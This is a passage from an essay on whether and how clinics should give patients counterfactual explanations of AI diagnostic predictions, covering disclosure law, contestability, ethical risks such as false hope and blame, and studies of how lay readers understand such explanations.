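When neither EU regulation applies, a patient can still rely on the doctor's duty to inform her. In the American case *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon had not told his patient that a back operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. The appeals court held that a doctor must disclose whatever a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant in deciding, including the alternatives and the likely result of having no treatment. Roughly half of US states use this standard, and the others judge disclosure by what doctors customarily tell patients.

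The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar standard in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor didn't mention it, believing that women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean, and the baby was born with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. In 2023 it added that doctors decide which alternatives are reasonable, provided a responsible body of medical opinion supports their judgment.

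Both judgments entitle the patient to a comparison between treatments. "Why a normal birth rather than a caesarean?" asks what difference it would make to the same patient if the doctor acted differently, and answering it takes evidence about outcomes under each option. A counterfactual explanation describes how the same model's output would change if the patient were different. "If your glucose were 5.5, the model would put you in the low-risk class" is contrastive and true, but it can't satisfy the duty because it contains no evidence about the outcomes of treatment.

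A contrastive explanation could still contain a fact that the patient ought to know. For example, a woman might resemble the invented patient but have a usual glucose of 5.6, only 0.07 above the level at which the model switches class. If single readings vary as assumed earlier, about four in ten of her tests would put her in the low-risk class. If her doctor proposes metformin because of her class, a reasonable person would probably want to know this first, since repeating the test is an obvious alternative to starting the drug.

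Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (*Michigan Law Review*) that the software's part in a diagnosis is itself a material fact under *Canterbury*. American courts already consider who does the work when one surgeon replaces another, a trainee takes part or a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for reading. Rodriguez proposes requiring doctors to tell patients when AI goes from being a background tool to taking a meaningful part in a diagnostic or treatment judgement. The proposal gives patients no veto over the software and doesn't require anyone to explain how it works, so a clinic could comply without offering any contrastive explanation.

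The analogy with a substitute surgeon is strong when the patient is about to choose a treatment. It is weaker in Rodriguez's opening example, where a patient hears that a scan shows no tumour and learns only weeks later that an algorithm had ruled out cancer. She had no treatment to accept or refuse, although she might have asked for a second reading. It would also be hard to say when a program that only reorders a radiologist's worklist starts to take a meaningful part. Some legislatures require disclosure despite these difficulties. A 2025 Texas law, for example, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients.

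Rules that require reasons are easier to find for insurers than for doctors. In California, a health plan that refuses treatment as medically unnecessary must give the patient a clear written explanation that includes its criteria and clinical reasons. A contrastive explanation suits this duty well. For example, "We would have approved the scan after six weeks of physiotherapy" gives the criterion and addresses the insurer's decision, which is what the patient wants to change. She would still need the clinical reason for requiring six weeks.

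### A right to contest the diagnosis

Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, argue for a broader right, which would apply whenever a health professional uses AI advice. They hold that patients are entitled to protect themselves from harm, discrimination and invasions of privacy, and that a bare right to disagree is empty without the information to back it up. They derive 13 items of information from four things that a patient might contest. A sentence such as "if your glucose were 5.5, the model would put you in the low-risk class" supplies few of them:

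| What the patient contests | Information she needs | What the sentence supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The use of her data | The types of data; their sources | One type of data |
| Possible bias | The training data; who labelled them; the tests for bias | Nothing |
| The program's performance | Its accuracy; how developers tested it; the key indicators; the alternative diagnoses and their probabilities; what would lead to reconsideration | One indicator, one alternative without its probability, and one change that would switch the class |
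| The division of work | The program's part; the staff's part; who is responsible | Nothing |

The last item under performance is the closest to a counterfactual explanation. But a change that would switch the model's predicted class, such as taking the tablets that lower the blood marker, would not necessarily make the doctor reconsider.

One objection is that nobody asks this much of doctors, whose reasoning is also partly hidden. Ploug and Holm agree that a double standard would be unjustified and want requirements for doctors too, though different ones, since it makes no sense to ask for a doctor's training data. Another objection is that explainable programs are less accurate. Ploug and Holm reply that their list doesn't require anyone to follow the model's calculations, so a hospital can use any model. They concede that gathering the information and training staff to explain it would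 cost money. To limit the burden, they would give the full list only to patients who contest a diagnosis and tell the others only that AI advice played a part.

The reply about accuracy is convincing for most of the list, because accuracy figures and data sources are available for any model. It is less convincing for the key indicators, because those used by a neural network that reads X-rays may have no clear medical meaning, as the disputes over altered images showed.

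The list also omits the program's objective. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* includes it among the things a user should be able to question, because a system that works from an insurer's perspective may favour different outcomes from one that works from the patient's. A counterfactual explanation holds the objective and the threshold fixed. The woman who missed the prevention course could learn that a glucose above 6.0 would have got her a place without learning that the clinic had set the threshold to match its budget.

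The EU judgment supports Ploug and Holm's view of what an explanation is for. Five years earlier, they had argued that the GDPR should be read in terms of contesting decisions. But the judgment requires much less information than they do, and the right it interprets is clearly established only for fully automated decisions. In their 2025 paper, Ploug and Holm argue that patients who are surprised by a diagnosis need a contrastive explanation, and that AI systems often can't provide one. This is a fair criticism of the methods they discuss, such as heatmaps and feature rankings, but they don't discuss counterfactual explanations.

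Being surprised by a diagnosis is different from suspecting that something is wrong with it. A patient who suspects that the diagnosis is wrong, or that a company's interests have influenced it, may get nothing useful from an explanation of the model and may need another doctor to look at her case. In 2025, Ploug, Holm and three colleagues proposed a right to a second opinion alongside the right to an explanation, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination*.

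## Deciding whether to show it: hope, blame and unequal burdens

Where the law doesn't require an explanation, a clinic has to decide whether to give one. A true counterfactual explanation can harm the patient who hears it, but withholding it can also wrong her. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed most of the arguments on both sides, usually for decisions about loans, jobs or bail, and hardly any rest on studies of patients.

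### False hope

Tablets could lower the marker patient's high reading and move her into the "well" class while she stayed ill. False hope would do more than disappoint her, because she might put off the drug that treats the illness while she waited for the tablets to work. Her doctor can guard against this by telling her that the tablets don't treat the illness, so the risk of false hope is an objection only to giving the explanation without that warning. Only experiments with readers can show how many patients would take in the warning.

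Often, though, the doctor doesn't know whether the change would help. *The crucial role of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in improving health care* (2025) imagines an oncology clinic that empowers patients by showing them how taking their medicines as prescribed, or staying active during chemotherapy, could change their predicted outcome. But patients with milder disease find it easier to stay active, so a model trained on past records would link activity to better outcomes even if activity made no difference. Until a trial measures the effect of activity, the doctor can honestly say only that active patients have done better and that nobody knows how much of that is due to the activity.

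A patient can also make the suggested change and still not get the class she hoped for. Suppose a rehabilitation course has 20 places and a patient learns what change would have got her one. By the time she has made it, other patients may have improved their scores too. Fonseca and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated people acting on such advice while the competition changed, and found that the advice stayed reliable under only a small set of conditions.

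Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, suggest giving the advice an expiry date and honouring it until then. They also describe a rule from European law under which a person gets the milder of the old and new criteria. Either would work for the rehabilitation course, because the clinic decides who gets a place, but not for a diagnosis. A clinic that kept classing people as well under last year's threshold would be making the commitment to misclassification that König and colleagues warned about.

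### Blame

"If you had weighed less, the program would have put you in the low-risk class" can sound like blame. A filter for actionable changes removes the invented patient's age from the explanation, although age adds to her score. In a larger model, it would also remove her family history. The explanation then includes only things that somebody could hold her responsible for, which makes her risk look more like her own doing than it is, even by the model's calculation. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) object more generally that explanations designed to be actionable shift responsibility onto the individual.

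The sentence also leaves out why she weighs what she does. Suppose she gained the weight as a common side effect of an antipsychotic drug that the same clinic prescribed. The explanation would still be faithful, but the most useful response might be for her psychiatrist to review the prescription.

Very demanding advice makes the problem worse. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give the example of a would-be pilot with poor eyesight who can qualify only by having risky surgery. Recommending the surgery suggests that people who decline it "have only themselves to blame for their situation". They connect such self-blame to Case and Deaton's research on despair and early death among middle-aged white Americans. But that research concerned a whole population and didn't test whether a computer's advice causes despair, so the link is a conjecture for patients.

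They propose limiting how burdensome a recommendation may be. If even the easiest route exceeds the limit, the person still sees it, along with a statement that it's probably too onerous to pursue. For example, the invented patient would have to lose nearly a third of her weight to bring her probability down to 25%, and a clinic could tell her plainly that it doesn't expect this of her. The clinic could also count how many patients have no route within the limit. If most of them don't, the problem is probably the model or the conditions in which the patients live.

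Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, are wary of such limits because whoever sets one has to know what a person can manage, and a patient who hears that a change is too hard may wrongly come to believe it. The objection is fair when a bank sends the explanation to an applicant it has never met, but a doctor can ask the patient what she thinks she could do. Asking is also a better way to avoid blaming her than leaving out her weight, which she probably already suspects matters.

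### Traits the patient can't change

An explanation that mentions a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or past self-harm might distress her, and she can't change any of these. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien argue that leaving out fixed traits makes sense in a recommendation, but that in an explanation it can hide both the main reason for the decision and any bias.

Age is the easy case among fixed traits. Telling the hypothetical patient that her age raises her score does her little harm and may relieve her of some blame, since it shows that part of her risk is nobody's fault. A clinic that leaves fixed traits out of its explanations to be kind also denies patients this relief.

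Explanations that cite ethnicity are harder to decide about. The patient may mistake a statistical pattern for a fact about her body, when the model may have picked up differences in income or access to care. But if the clinic doesn't tell her that the model used her ethnicity, she can't object to it. The clinic needs to tell her that her ethnicity affected the prediction and that nobody has shown why.

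Past self-harm is the strongest case for withholding part of an explanation. In the mortality models from Cambridgeshire and Peterborough, one explanation linked a low predicted probability of death to earlier self-harm. A patient could read that as reassurance, or even as a reason to self-harm again, and the pattern may have come from how the records were made. A clinic can tell her that the program used her history of self-harm, which she may want to contest, without giving her a counterfactual that nobody understands. The reason to withhold the counterfactual is the foreseeable danger, which no experiment on patients could ethically test.

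Venkatasubramanian and Alfano add that programmers shouldn't decide alone which traits count as changeable. They recommend panels that include affected people and experts from other fields. In a clinic, such a panel could include patients with the illness.

### Unequal burdens

A model can be equally accurate for two groups even when people in one group have to change much more to get a different prediction. Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020) show this in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, with a credit card example that also applies to a clinic. Suppose a diabetes model is always right, and half the women in each of two districts are high-risk, with scores above a threshold of 0. Scores are normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first district and 2 in the second. The average high-risk woman then has a score of 0.8 in the first district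 and 1.6 in the second. If each point of BMI lost lowers the score by 0.25, as it does for the invented patient, these women have to lose an average of 3.2 and 6.4 points to reach the threshold. Comparing error rates would not reveal this difference, because they are zero in both districts.

von Kügelgen and colleagues also propose a test for individuals. The advice is fair to a person if the change would have cost her the same had she belonged to a different protected group. They tried the test on census records, using a classifier that didn't receive sex, age or nationality. In the most extreme case, a married woman of 38 or over, not a US national, worked 25 hours a week without pay. Her cheapest route to the favourable class was to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67. Had she been a male US national of the same age group, the causal model would have given her more schooling and longer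 hours, and the cheapest route would have been a professional degree and a job in the private sector, at a cost of 5.5.

The size of that gap is somewhat doubtful. The woman's cost is exactly the number of extra hours, which suggests that one more hour a week counted as much as one more step of education. A professional degree then counts as a smaller change than six extra hours of work, so the figures have the same units problem that made the nearest-case search switch between glucose and BMI. The causal graph was also an assumption. Still, 92 hours a week is more than 13 hours a day with no day off, which is unreasonable advice whatever units are used.

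One remedy is to change the classifier. In simulations, training only on features that the protected trait doesn't influence made the burden equal for each individual, but accuracy fell from 86–91% to 58–67%. Few clinics could accept that, since the extra wrong diagnoses would harm patients too. The other remedy is to change people's circumstances, as when a government subsidises the poorer members of one group. A health service could offer free exercise classes or a dietitian in the second district, which would make the same advice easier to follow without altering anyone's diagnosis.

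Two patients with identical records can also face different burdens. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien draw on the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they are actually able to do and be. People differ in how much they can achieve with the same resources. Someone with depression, for example, needs more support to reach the same level of motivation. If two women each have to lose 5.2 points of BMI, a gym pass may be enough for one but not for the other, who is depressed.

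They therefore recommend offering several options that differ in the time and resources they take, but not so many that the choice becomes confusing. A survey they cite found that only 16 of 60 recourse methods were designed to offer varied options. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) likewise argues that a fair classifier doesn't guarantee fair recourse. None of this work measured the burden a change places on a patient.

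Unequal burdens are a poor reason to withhold a contrastive explanation. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano point out that the well-off already have more recourse, since they can pay a lawyer or call in a favour. Similarly, a patient with a doctor in the family can find out what would change her predicted diagnosis without the clinic's help, so patients without such connections lose most if the clinic tells nobody.

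### Choosing among true explanations

The invented patient's clinic could truthfully tell her that, with the rest of her record unchanged, either a glucose of 5.5 or a BMI of 18 would have put her in the low-risk class. (If her glucose fell as she lost weight, a BMI of 25.8 would be enough.) The glucose explanation points towards metformin and the BMI explanation towards a weight-loss programme. If the clinic earns money from the programme, it can steer her there without telling her anything false. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this explanation hacking and compare it to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that gives a significant result.

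Steering can also be well meant. A doctor who believes that weight loss is best for a patient might show her only the explanation that mentions weight. Doctors already stress some reasons over others, and every short explanation leaves something out. But here the patient may think the computer singled out her weight when her doctor did, which would give the doctor's advice an authority it doesn't have.

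One remedy that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh discuss is to pre-register the method, as researchers do with their analyses. A clinic would fix the distance measure, the filters and the number of explanations before it saw any patient's results, so staff couldn't choose them case by case. But a software company could still try several distance measures in advance and register the one that most often points to its own product. The clinic would also have to publish the reasons for its choice and let patients ask about changes that the program didn't pick.

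Sullivan and Kasirzadeh conclude that explanations should aim at understanding instead of action. That goes too far for patients, who usually want to know what to do. But a patient can't judge a recommendation about her weight unless she understands that glucose counts for more in her score. The argument shows only that clinics or vendors could steer patients in this way, and how often they do is unknown.

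### When the patient wants the diagnosis

Most writers on recourse assume that people want to leave the class a model puts them in. A patient may instead need a diagnosis to get therapy, sick pay or a school's support. Suppose a program uses a questionnaire to refer people with probable depression to a therapist. It tells a man who missed the threshold that he would have been referred if he had reported poor sleep on most days instead of several. He then knows which answer could get him referred at his next assessment.

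*Transparency Through the Lens of Recourse and Manipulation* (2023) describes the trade-off in telling people how to change a decision. Doing so helps them make real improvements, but it also reveals the rule and makes misreporting easier. If many patients learned which answers lead to a referral, the questionnaire would become less informative, and someone more seriously ill might wait longer.

Two replies favour the patient. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano think manipulation may be justified when a system is blatantly unfair, as when a Black job-seeker changes their name so that employers will take their CV seriously. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien go further, arguing that gaming is no problem from the user's point of view because it helps people get what they value, so any reason to prevent it must come from other people's interests.

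That last claim doesn't hold in medicine. Someone who games a loan application still gets the money, but a patient treated for an illness he doesn't have may suffer side effects and wait longer for the right diagnosis, so some of the reasons against misreporting are his own. However, the man may have understated his sleep problems the first time out of embarrassment, and the explanation may lead him to a more accurate answer. His questionnaire answers alone can't show whether he is correcting himself or exaggerating, though a clinician who asks about his sleep might be able to tell.

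The risk that a patient will manipulate the prediction depends more on how easily she could alter the input than on how much she wants a particular result. She can't easily fake a laboratory blood test, so an explanation based on one gives her little help. Symptom reports are easier to change, but a follow-up interview guards against this better than withholding the explanation does, since patients can find many questionnaires and their cut-offs online.

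*Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption* (2025) reports a survey in Wales in which some health workers worried that patients would use AI against them, while members of the public worried that AI would be used to "gaslight" patients whose symptoms are hard to explain. The survey didn't measure misreporting. A clinic that hides its criteria to stop a few people from cheating gives other patients a reason to be suspicious.

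### The case for showing it

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give the fullest argument that people should have recourse. They borrow the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of a robust good, one that delivers a benefit across many possible circumstances. A friend, for instance, favours you now and would still favour you if things went badly. Similarly, someone with recourse can expect to be able to reverse a harmful decision, so she can make long-term plans and trust that they won't collapse. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also argue, following Kant, that human dignity rests on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life, which recourse protects.

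This argument supports showing explanations to patients, but less directly than it supports showing them to borrowers. The benefit is being able to reverse the decision, and a patient who can change her predicted class but not her illness has little of that benefit. A patient with false hope may also plan worse than one who knows nothing. Respect for her autonomy therefore requires the clinic to give her the explanation together with what it knows about causes and treatments.

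The argument is strongest when the record is wrong. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano distinguish an appeal, which corrects the data, from recourse in the narrow sense, which changes the person. They propose a message that covers both, telling the recipient whom to contact if the altered profile already describes her, and by what date to make the changes if it doesn't. An appeal requires only her attention. The patient may also be the only one who can spot the mistake, for example if she ate breakfast before a test that the clinic recorded as fasting.

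Motivation is a weaker reason to show the explanation. A definite target may encourage a patient to lose weight, but it may also discourage her if it's far away. The oncology clinic whose patients feel empowered is hypothetical. The closest evidence from real patients concerns their own use of chatbots. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 people in China and surveyed 546 others who had used AI to interpret symptoms. Survey respondents who rated the AI's explanations more highly also said they understood their doctors' diagnoses better, and those who reported better understanding tended to trust doctors somewhat more.

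The study gives some reason to doubt that direct access to AI explanations ruins trust between patients and doctors. It can't show that the explanations caused the trust, because it surveyed each person only once, and trusting people may rate both chatbots and doctors highly. The AI consultation and the medical visit also didn't have to concern the same illness. None of the reported measures covered contrastive explanations, blame or changes in behaviour.

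Withholding an explanation can wrong a patient even if no harm follows. She lives with the consequences of the predicted diagnosis, and a clinic that hides the reason for it decides for her what she can bear to know. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (2026) argues for requirements graded by risk, with clear reasoning and case-by-case auditing for systems used in emergency triage, acute diagnosis and critical care. Its main concern is that clinicians should be able to question an output at the bedside, but patients are affected too, because a doctor who has no honest account of the output can't give them one. A clinic may have good reasons not to send every patient a list of altered records, but it needs much better ones to refuse an explanation to a patient who asks.

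### Three policies

A clinic can show the explanation to the patient directly, have a clinician show it to her, or keep it for audit. Each policy suits different conditions:

| Policy | Conditions that favour it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Show it directly | The patient can check the value herself, or the clinic controls what the class leads to | She takes a change of prediction for a change of condition |
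| Show it through a clinician | A treatment choice depends on it, the causes are uncertain, or the trait is sensitive | The clinician shows only the explanation that suits the advice |
| Keep it for audit | Nobody knows why the model uses the feature, or the purpose is to find bias | The patient never learns of a fault that affected her |

Showing the explanation directly to the patient works best for corrections and for places on a course, but it assumes that the patient is well enough to respond. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano imagine a hospital patient on morphine whose insurer refuses to pay for a "non-routine" treatment, and argue that family or friends must be able to act for her. A patient portal should therefore let patients name someone to receive the explanation.

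*Acute myocardial infarction prognosis prediction with reliable and interpretable artificial intelligence system* (2024) describes a tool for clinicians. After a patient's heart attack, the clinician chooses a recovery plan, and the program shows how the patient's predicted outcome would change. According to the article, this tests the plan's effect on the AI's output. A clinician who knows that limit can combine the output with trial evidence before speaking to the patient, but a patient who saw the new percentage on a screen would probably take it for her real chance of recovery.

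Patients also seem to want a doctor involved. In the focus groups for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), one patient said of responsibility, "There has to be a physician behind it." The physicians accepted this but pointed out that they don't control how the systems work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found 13 papers that leave responsibility with the clinician and two that observe how much influence developers and vendors now have over the decision. So this policy needs clinicians who have time for the conversation and can see all the explanations, including those that don't fit their advice. Otherwise, they would do little more for the patient than sign off on the program's output.

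Audit has different requirements. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) holds that explanations for auditing must be as faithful to the model as possible, so the auditor should switch off the filters that remove fixed traits. Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, recommend recording for regulators how the model responds when only a patient's sex, race or social background changes. But an audit protects patients only if somebody acts on it. If it finds a fault that may have changed a patient's diagnosis, the clinic no longer has a reason to withhold the explanation and should tell her and reassess her.

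A clinic can combine these policies because one prediction has many explanations. The invented patient could see her recorded glucose on the portal and report a mistake, discuss her weight with her doctor, and leave the test for ethnic bias to an auditor. This division rests on argument, but the clinic could test it by randomly assigning patients to receive explanations directly, through a clinician or only on request, and comparing how many errors they corrected, which treatments they chose and how much they blamed themselves.

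## Wording the explanation, and how lay readers understand it

A clinic that decides to show the invented patient her explanation still has to choose the words. The search produces two numbers, the glucose of 6.4 mmol/L in her record and the 5.5 in her nearest low-risk case. The shortest sentence the clinic could print from them is "If your glucose were 5.5, you would be at low risk." Experiments with readers can help the clinic improve this wording, but most ask people to rate explanations, which measures whether people like them. Fewer test what people know or believe after reading an explanation, and those results are often less favorable.

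### What readers like

*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news item from November, describes a study of clinical scenarios with physicians and patient proxies, who answer in a patient's place. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms, but the proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual reasoning than the physicians were. Proxies don't have to live with the diagnosis, so their satisfaction may not match that of real patients.

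Clinicians, by contrast, valued attribution explanations, which show how much each feature contributed to a prediction, above counterfactual ones for trust, understanding and influence in the user study *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*. For the invented patient, an attribution would be that glucose added 0.6 points to her score, BMI 0.4 and age 0.3. If clinicians choose the software, patients may get the kind of explanation they like less. But both kinds could help her, since the attribution mentions her age and the counterfactual sentence doesn't.

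Lay readers don't always prefer a contrastive explanation. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) found that people rated complete explanations highest overall, though the ratings varied with the situation. In a medical scenario, people rated a comparison with somebody else about as highly as a complete explanation, and in a driving scenario they did the same for a comparison of today's journey with the usual one. For a patient, such comparisons would address "why me and not my sister?" and "why now and not two years ago?", which the usual nearest-case search doesn't answer.

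The format of an explanation can matter more than its content. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) showed members of the public and medical students descriptions of fictional patients, along with each patient's cancer risk as calculated by QCancer, a British prediction tool. One patient was a 65-year-old heavy smoker who had trouble swallowing and a predicted risk of 31.9%. Some readers saw a conventional chart of each feature's importance. Others saw a chart or text showing how the predicted risk would change if one feature at a time returned to a healthy baseline. Readers felt they understood the text better than the conventional chart, and they trusted it more. The chart showing the same information as the text had no such advantage.

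A clinic should therefore probably write its explanations as sentences, but a sentence that readers find clear and trustworthy can still mislead them. For example, one of the features that went back to baseline was difficulty swallowing, but relieving that symptom would not remove a tumour.

Developers usually compare explanation programs by computed measures, such as how close the altered record is to the real one and how few features change. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven such measures with 167 people's ratings of 85 altered records. The records came from models that predicted heart disease, obesity level, or whether a mushroom was poisonous. Each record received about 24 sets of ratings for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. The measures correlated only weakly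 with the ratings, the pattern differed between the three datasets, and combining several measures didn't reliably improve the match. With 25 to 30 records per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, so it may have missed moderate ones.

The computed measures are still worth keeping despite that result. One of the seven was whether a second model classified the altered record the same way, which readers couldn't have seen from the table. This measure gives evidence about an explanation's stability that readers' opinions can't. A clinic needs both kinds of evidence because neither can replace the other.

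Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, studied choices instead of ratings. They gave 20 online workers 20 rejected loan applications, each with two suggested changes that would have led to approval, and asked which was more acceptable. The workers picked the change closer to the original application in 63.81% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance, and the one that altered fewer features in about 69%.

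The figure of 63.81% needs care, because the researchers selected only pairs on which two distance measures disagreed. One measure was a plain sum of the changes, and the other gave extra weight to changes the researchers thought were hard to make. The weighted measure matched people's choices only 36.29% of the time, so weighting by the researchers' guesses about difficulty matched less often than ignoring difficulty. The workers also disagreed with each other. When they ranked five features by preference for changing them, one placed credit score next to loan amount at one end of the ranking and another placed it at the opposite end.

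A second study, with 41 people over two days, produced a model of each person's choices. The model discards any suggestion that goes beyond what that person would accept, then picks the least burdensome of the rest by that person's own weights. It predicted 84.37% of choices. A doctor can get much of the same information by asking the patient.

### What readers understand

Asking people whether they understood an explanation doesn't show whether they did. In the study by Liedeker and colleagues, a single underlying factor accounted for 74% of the variation in the five ratings, so people who called an explanation understandable may mostly have been reporting that they liked it.

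A better test is whether the reader can use the explanation. The psychologist Byrne (2026) reviews such tests in *Imaginative Thought*. Participants see an AI system's decisions on many cases, each with an explanation, and then predict its decisions on new cases. Their predictions were more accurate with counterfactual explanations than with none. Matched causal explanations, which use "because" instead of "if", helped just as much, though people rated the counterfactual ones as more helpful.

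The invented patient will read one explanation of one prediction, so she will have less chance than these participants had to learn how the model works. The same test would still show whether she had mistaken 5.5 for a general cut-off.

Counterfactual explanations also persuade people. Byrne describes experiments based on a problem in which 600 people face a deadly disease. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Most people choose the certain option. When an AI system recommended the opposite of what they had chosen, only a fifth to a quarter switched, compared with about half when a human expert did so. When the system added that the outcome in earlier cases would have been worse with the option it had not recommended, between a third and nearly a half switched. The corresponding "because" explanation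 did not have this effect.

Both programmes save 200 people on average, so switching was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The experiments therefore measured whether people changed their minds, not whether they made better decisions. They suggest that a doctor should be especially careful when repeating a program's counterfactual explanation, because the patient hears persuasive wording from someone she is already inclined to believe.

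A persuasive explanation does most harm when the prediction is wrong. *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, tested this with 623 lay people, who tried to tell melanoma from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians, who made open-ended diagnoses of skin diseases. Some participants saw only an AI prediction, while others also saw an explanation, such as a text written by a language model. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the main results:

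| Group | AI prediction | Change in accuracy with a written explanation | Change with the prediction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | Correct | +13.4% | A smaller gain |
| Lay people | Wrong | −21.1% | −14.6% |
| Physicians | All cases | +17.7% | +25.8% |

The difference between the two figures for physicians was not statistically significant, and the written explanations made physicians' confidence better match whether they were right. Lay people often became more confident regardless of whether the prediction was right. The two groups had different tasks, so medical training may not be the only reason they differed. None of the explanations was counterfactual, but there is no obvious reason why a lay person who can't judge one kind of explanation for a mole could judge another.

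Orson Xu of Columbia University led the study. His department's article, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, describes the resulting problem for doctors, who have to diagnose a patient and also persuade her to give up the wrong diagnosis she arrived with.

Altered medical images are also hard for lay readers to interpret. Mertes and colleagues designed GANterfactual (2022), which alters chest X-rays, for people without medical training. Mattioli and Pelillo prefer it to heatmaps. A lay reader can compare the real and altered X-rays and see what changed, but can't judge whether the changed area looks like pneumonia or an artefact of the program. A patient shown these images needs someone with her who can read an X-ray.

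Explanations helped more in a much larger experiment with written reports. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) asked 4,302 online workers whether excerpts from radiology reports described something normal or abnormal. Some worked without AI, some saw an AI prediction, and some saw a prediction with an explanation. The explanations improved performance. They also made people more likely to correct a wrong first impression, even when the AI prediction was wrong too.

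The difference from the dermatology study may be due to the material being explained. A lay reader can partly check an explanation of a written report against its text, but she can do little to check an explanation of a mole photograph unless she knows what melanoma looks like. The invented patient is somewhere in between, since she can check that the glucose figure is hers but not whether the model's prediction is right. Genc and colleagues also found that explanations helped most when the AI system's confidence was high or the reader's was low. Many patients will be unsure about their own diagnosis, so an explanation may influence them more than it would a volunteer.

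*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* reports the most encouraging result, from an experiment in which 628 people picked exercises for fictional clients. The researchers built one model to recommend an exercise and another to predict which exercise a typical person would pick. The explanation focused on the difference between the two, for example that both exercises suited the client's abilities and equipment but the recommended one built more muscle. People who read these explanations later chose better on their own than people who read an ordinary list of reasons, and their decisions with AI help were no less accurate.

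People learned less from a contrast with a randomly chosen exercise, though the difference was only marginally significant. They learned about as much when asked for their own choice first as when it was predicted, but they felt less competent and less in control. The study measured only short-term effects, and its explanations concerned exercise, not the workings of a model. Nobody has tested this approach with a diagnosis, but for the invented patient it would mean answering the reason she probably has in mind. If she assumes that her weight put her in the high-risk class, her doctor could say that her weight counted but her glucose counted for more.

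A conversation could do the same by letting the patient say what puzzles her. Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025) built a chatbot for this purpose in *Show Me How*. It connects a language model to a neural network that predicts cardiovascular disease and to a program that searches for altered records. The search may change only features that a person can act on, and a set of rules removes advice that makes no medical sense, such as telling an overweight young patient to exercise less. A language model then checks whether the advice is practical. In a study with 34 people, the chatbot made the recommendations easier to act on, and people who had used chatbots before benefited more than novices.

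Part of the design works against understanding, however. The researchers advise prompting the language model to give causal reasoning for each recommendation, but the model behind the altered records can't supply that reasoning. The language model may give a medically sound reason from its general knowledge or one that is only plausible, and the user would have trouble telling which. The researchers added suggested opening questions after four people who tried an early prototype didn't know how to start the conversation. Adding "Would changing this number make me healthier, or only change the prediction?" to those questions could help.

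### What readers come to believe about causes

A reader can understand exactly what a model would have predicted and still draw the wrong conclusion about her body. Psychologists have long known that "if only" thoughts affect judgements of cause. In one of Byrne's examples, a runner takes a painkiller that makes her tired and narrowly loses a race. People blamed the painkiller more when she could have taken another one without side effects than when the alternative would have tired her just as much.

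Thoughts about how an outcome could have been different also tend to focus on what the person could have controlled. In another experiment, a woman chooses one of two sealed envelopes and fails to solve the hard multiplication inside in her head within 30 seconds. People who completed the sentence "it wouldn't have happened if" mostly wrote that she should have chosen the other envelope. People who completed "it happened because" mentioned things outside her control, such as the time limit, as often as her choice. Participants wrote these explanations rather than reading them, but the results suggest that an "if" sentence about a patient's weight is more likely to lead readers to blame her than a "because" sentence that also mentions her age.

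Tešić and Hahn (2022) directly tested how counterfactual explanations affect causal beliefs, in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*. They told 93 people that a friend wanted a higher salary and asked about nine factors. Some plausibly raise pay, such as an advanced degree, some are more likely to result from high pay, such as renting a penthouse, and some seem irrelevant, such as owning an office plant.

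One group was told nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had used the factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third group also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted £30,000 or more if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, whether people with each factor would earn more and whether they would recommend it to Tom to raise his salary.

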